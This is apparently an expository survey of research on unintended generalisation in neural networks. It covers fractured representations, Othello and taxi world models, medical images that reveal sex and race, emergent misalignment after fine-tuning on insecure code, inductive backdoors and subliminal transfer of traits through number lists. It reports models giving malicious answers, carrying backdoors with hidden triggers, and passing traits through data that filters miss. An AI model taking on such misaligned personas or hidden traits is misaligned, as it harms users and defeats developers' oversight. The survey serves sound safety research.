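Two networks can give the same outputs when only one of them is organised around a regularity, as with the two past-tense programs. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared such pairs in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). Each network drew a single picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites from a set of randomly altered pictures, and the site then altered those favourites further. Kumar and colleagues trained the other network with SGD to reproduce the finished picture.

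The Picbreeder and SGD networks produced almost identical pictures of a skull. When the researchers varied single weights in the Picbreeder network, they found that some controlled recognisable features, so changing one could open the mouth or close an eye. In the SGD network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture without any clear theme. The Picbreeder network also had units that treated the left and right sides alike, while the SGD network appeared to have learned the two halves separately.

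Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it splits a single regularity, such as symmetry, into unconnected pieces, and entangled because it mixes those pieces with parts of other features. As in the 1986 symmetry experiment, there are no held-out examples that could distinguish the networks. However, Picbreeder differs from SGD in many ways. For example, people chose the pictures, and each result came from a long series of different ones. Training a network to copy one picture also puts little pressure on it to learn a reusable representation of symmetry, whereas a language model's training data contains the same regularities in many contexts. The comparison therefore doesn't show how common fractured weights are in large models.

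Freeborn takes a similar view of neural networks in general but gives them more credit. On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property to the extent that it makes predictions using an internal model that tracks the property rather than merely memorising examples. The parts of the model also need a stable connection to the world, such as the convention that a particular token stands for the square C4. This kind of understanding doesn't require consciousness or language. Freeborn argues that Othello-GPT has it, and so does a network that has grokked modular addition.

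Even so, Freeborn expects the understanding in most networks to be fractured. Such a network tracks real patterns, but through many local rules instead of a few general ones, and each rule may work only for some inputs. Flexible networks have room for many local rules, and gradient descent often finds a set of them that works before it finds a general rule. Once the loss is low, the network is under little pressure to reorganise. Networks trained on modular addition are an exception, because the general rule is simple and weight decay favours it.

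Freeborn's account explains how a network can do well on hard problems and badly on easy ones. But almost any mix of successes and failures would fit it, unless researchers say in advance which inputs the local rules cover.

### Tests that can tell the difference

One way to find those limits is to change something that should make no difference. Covering the metal marker on an X-ray doesn't change the patient's lungs, so it shouldn't change the diagnosis. A related test for sequence models is to force a detour, since a wrong turn doesn't change the street map. But when a network fails this test, the failure doesn't show which part of the network is at fault. In the taxi network trained on random walks, the map was good but the position signal was weak. Beckmann and colleagues could distinguish the two only by editing the activations, which required deciding beforehand which features to look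 for.

A network can be tested on a new task without finding its features. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues randomly assigned a 0 or 1 to each Othello board and trained networks further on a small set of games with these labels. If a network organises games by their boards, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, even when neither was in the training set. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for treating different boards differently. A transformer without that earlier training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict Othello moves gave the network no advantage on this test, although probes and edits suggest that such networks contain a representation of the board.

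Another result from the same study helps reconcile these findings. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, they often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to choose a legal move. They also tended to give similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves. Next-move prediction encourages this because it doesn't directly require a network to tell two boards apart until their legal moves differ.

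A network can group positions in this way and still have a map. Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the taxi network trained on random walks. For 91% of intersections, the activations were closer to the average for intersections with the same legal moves than to the average for any other group. The network could still distinguish nearly all of the intersections, and the grouping made its mistakes less harmful, because if it confused two intersections with the same legal moves, its next move was still legal.

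## Can a model learn regularities that its makers did not see or intend?

Nobody programmed the taxi network to group intersections by their legal moves, though it was easy to see afterwards why the grouping helped. Other networks have learned patterns that specialists had never noticed in their own data, or have generalized from narrow training to topics absent from the training examples. Someone who had read every example beforehand might still not have predicted these results.

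### Sex and race in medical images

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network to tell men's retinas from women's in ordinary retinal photographs, which ophthalmologists did not know how to do. Given one photograph of each, it ranked the pair correctly 97% of the time, according to the review *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*. It also estimated age to within 3.3 years on average, but when given a smoker and a non-smoker, it ranked the smoker higher only 71% of the time. The training labels gave each patient's sex, but nobody could say which features of the photographs were associated with it.

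Maps of the regions that most influenced the network highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula (the area of sharpest vision). Such maps show where the signal is but don't identify it. Later work mostly located the signal more precisely. The network in Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, relied partly on the fovea, the centre of the macula. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, another review, reports that this network was 86.5% accurate on photographs from the collection it was trained on and 78.6% accurate on those from elsewhere. Some of what the network learned may therefore have been specific to the original collection, like the hospital markers on X-rays.

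A network that recognises sex can use it to predict other things. In *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) examined this with retinal images from 3,000 Qataris. For instance, a network could estimate testosterone fairly well just by telling men from women.

Radiologists find a patient's self-reported race even harder to see in an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict it, and the networks ranked pairs of patients correctly 91–99% of the time, including on images from other hospitals. Two obvious proxies, body-mass index and the diseases present, scored only 55% and 61% on the same measure. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that they no longer looked like X-rays. In 2024 William Lotter traced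 part of the signal to how technicians take and process the images, by showing that changes to the simulated contrast and framing shifted the predictions.

A network can also encode race without being trained to predict it. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared the features that a general-purpose X-ray model computed for different groups of patients, and found significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons by sex and race. This doesn't prove that a diagnosis built on those features would use race. But information about race stays in the training X-rays even if it is deleted from the patients' records, and a radiologist who checked every image would not see it.

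### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations and searched for directions that separated AlphaZero's preferred lines of play from worse ones. They kept a concept only if it was unusual in human games and another network could learn it from example positions.

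Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four improved. With so few players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice. The study, which *PNAS* published in 2025, is still good evidence that people can learn some of the regularities they have missed.

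Nobody could have inspected AlphaZero's training data in advance, because the data did not exist until the network played the games. The rules of chess determine in principle which moves are best, but nobody could have worked out from them which concepts the network would form.

### Facts that no example states

A language model can also combine evidence scattered across its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes fine-tuning a model on distances between known cities and one city labelled only with a code number. No example named that city or its country. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions that depended on this, without seeing any of the distances in its prompt or reasoning step by step.

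One distance places the hidden city on a circle around a known city. A second usually leaves two possible points, and a third is normally enough to tell which is right. The model already encoded much about where Paris is, so linking the code number to Paris would lower the loss on all the examples at once.

In another experiment, a model trained on records of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, though any single flip could have come from a fair coin. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated hidden structures. Even so, it limits what censoring a dataset can achieve, since deleting every statement of a fact may leave enough indirect evidence for a model to reconstruct it.

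### Can a model describe what it was trained to do?

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options, using examples that never mentioned risk. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, while models trained on the safer options described themselves as more cautious. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a similar case from the earlier work, in which a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure".

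A model could describe its own learned behavior accurately without anything like self-examination. Researchers often fine-tune a model with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and adds a trainable matrix of low rank (a sum of a few outer products) to it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce accurate self-descriptions. Nearly all of its effect came from a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. A vector that points towards risk could make the model choose risky options and also make it more likely to use the word "risky" when describing itself.

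*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites a study that is harder to explain this way. In it, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had trained on records of that behaviour.

Asking a model about itself can therefore reveal something not stated in its training data. But Bozoukov and colleagues found that this ability was not universal and had a separate representation for each task, so an accurate answer about gambling wouldn't imply an accurate answer about code. Betley and colleagues found that models with a backdoor could sometimes report having one but could not normally name its trigger.

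### Insecure code and malicious answers

In February 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an unwelcome kind of generalisation, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers on unrelated topics, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions chosen to show the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

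Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code was identical with or without that stated purpose, so the effect depended on what the request implied about the answer.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers in any subject, but not after training on the correct ones. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice. Safety training beforehand made no clear difference in these experiments.

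The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where a reasoning model wrote its own answers and received only a score that rewarded bad ones. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on something the model already represents. Further training on only 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

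### How common is emergent misalignment?

Misalignment rates vary widely. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work that trained Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models on insecure code and found that only the ones specialised for coding became misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility. All eight models also became less coherent, and some became less capable, which a single misalignment rate can hide.

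Some of the effect may have little to do with malice in the data. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports training models on odd but harmless preferences. After training on unpopular tastes in art and music, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. After training on a fondness for toilet humour and the like, 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) did. The paper compares these rates with 4.0% in an earlier study that used misaligned code. Each experiment produced 1,200 answers, but about 24% in the first and 13% in the second were too incoherent to count.

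*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. When the researchers repeatedly misaligned and realigned a model, one apparent change in its behaviour came largely from differences in the length of the training answers.

### A persona, or closeness to the training data?

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in terms of personas. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training, and found that a "toxic persona" feature was among those that had become more active. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. On this account, the easiest way for training to make a model give bad advice about cars is to strengthen a character who gives bad advice about everything.

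In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could raise the misalignment rate to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The regularity connecting insecure code to threats against humanity may therefore have come from ordinary fiction, which the developers included for other reasons.

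In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the original model's activations, before any harmful training. After that training, prompts further from the data got less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this from scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, so individual answers are harder to predict. Prompting a model to act as an evil character produced no such pattern, and they reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona.

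Changing the format of the data but not its content, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average. The direction in activation space associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on medical and financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77) but unrelated in models trained on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

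These results count against a universal misalignment direction, but they don't rule out persona features. Closeness predicts which prompts will be affected, but a persona could still explain why the affected answers are malicious and not just wrong. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before the narrow training could help predict its alignment scores afterwards. Developers would need to examine the training data and the model together to anticipate the effect.

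### Harmless facts that add up

In December 2025 Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues described other odd effects of small datasets in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. A model trained to use outdated names for birds sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it lived in an earlier century. Another dataset had 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each answer was harmless and true of many other people, but a model trained on all of them took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

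As with the hidden city, the examples together pointed to something that no single example did. Filtering the 90 answers by checking them one at a time would have given no reason to remove any of them.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that lists of numbers could carry a trait from one model to another. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on them. When the model was GPT-4.1 nano, the student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, though it had never seen the instruction about owls. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

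For comparison, the researchers trained students on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, and these students did not develop the preference. Shuffling the numbers across the teacher's answers greatly weakened the effect, and the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Misalignment could also pass through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

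Others have reproduced the basic result, though it varies by model and trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed it in Qwen2.5-7B, found it weaker in Gemma3-4B and saw almost none in Ministral8B. Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. But training on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals.

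Models can also pass on traits through data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found this effect in eight new tasks. When the task was summarising text, a preference for whales passed on at close to 100%, while one for giraffes didn't pass on at all. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions would transfer. It did in seven of eight models, and the size of the shift ranged from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

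### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. A simple example is a network with one hidden unit, no ReLU and three weights that all start at 1: w connects the input to the hidden unit, u connects the hidden unit to a main output, and v connects the hidden unit to a spare output. Training the teacher on a task that uses only the main output raises w and u to 1.2 and leaves v at 1. The teacher's spare output for an input of 1 still rises from 1 to 1.2, because both outputs depend on w.

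A student with the same starting weights now learns to copy only the teacher's spare output. Its own spare output is 0.2 too low, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises w and v to 1.02. The student's main output also rises from 1 to 1.02, towards the teacher's 1.44. An input of −1 would have changed the weights in the same way.

Suppose the student's v had started at −1. Its spare output would be −1, and raising it towards 1.2 would require lowering w. The same step would lower w to 0.78, which would move the main output away from the teacher's.

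For the general case, let Δ be the list of changes that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of how much each copied output would change per small change in each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. With half the squared difference as the loss, the student's first step is

step = η × JᵀJΔ

and its dot product with the teacher's change is

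Δ · step = η × |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It points partly towards the teacher unless JΔ is zero, which means the teacher's change didn't affect the copied outputs. If the teacher also took one small gradient step on its own loss, the student's step can't raise that loss, to a first approximation. This holds for any inputs, including noise.

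Zhang and Chen (2026) stress in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that this guarantee covers only the first step. After that, the student is no longer at the shared starting point. In their experiments, students learned more as the teacher moved further from the start, up to a certain distance, beyond which they learned less.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained students over many steps to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of pure noise. The students never saw a digit or a label, yet they identified digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. About 78% of their training steps pointed in a direction that also helped with digits, though the average cosine similarity between the copying and digit-recognition directions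 was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small component that helped with digits from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the students copied the spare outputs just as well as before.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that more spare outputs should transmit more, because they reveal more of the teacher's change. The researchers also explain that noise works better than structured images because it activates the network's features more evenly, so it is more likely to reveal the ones the task depends on.

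An ordinary output may reveal much less. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher network to swap the labels for trousers and sandals in pictures of clothing, then had student networks copy only its outputs for digits. Small convolutional students, which apply the same pattern detectors across the picture, learned almost nothing of the swap. A narrow fully connected student made the swap about 41% as often as its teacher.

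### What carries a preference in a language model

The theorem is about a student that copies a teacher's numerical outputs, but a language model trained on lists of numbers sees only the tokens the teacher chose. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

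This helps explain why some preferences don't transfer. In Qwen, the steering vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not make the original model favour those animals, and students didn't learn to favour them either. Across 16 animals, steering strength and transfer strength had a rank correlation of 0.75.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. In their experiments it was strongest for adapters of intermediate rank and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student, trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction and 13% without it, close to the original model's 9%.

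A LessWrong post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, replies that the earlier experiments used one learning rate for every rank and too little data. With a suitable learning rate and up to a million examples, the preference transferred at every rank and also when all the weights were trained. In one run, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly for a thousand steps before the word began to appear in sampled answers, so some reported failures may have come from tests that were too coarse. Calling the effect an "artifact" therefore seems too strong, but the post doesn't address its dependence on the prompt.

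### Is a shared start necessary?

The theorem shows that a shared start is enough for transfer in one small step, but it doesn't rule out transfer without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small Pythia and OLMo models that differed in random starting weights, training text or the order of that text. For each student, they compared the probability of naming the animal against the highest probability that any control student reached. The table shows how often students exceeded that maximum and, when they did, their median gain over their own matched control.

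| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |

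Transfer can occur between models with different starting weights, but it is usually weak. In Pythia models, the strongest cases often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. These results are hard to reconcile with *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which treats the teacher's mapping from preferences to numbers as essentially random and reversible only by a student with the same starting weights. Models trained on similar text may develop enough shared structure for a little of the signal to transfer.

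Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies. In Pythia, these lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer, but in OLMo they produced only 5–36%. Earlier studies of larger models had found that the order of the numbers mattered most, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

The signal can be very hard to detect in the data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists written by a Qwen teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary lists. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. Knowing which model wrote the lists, and whether the student started from the same weights, would have warned a developer better than this check.
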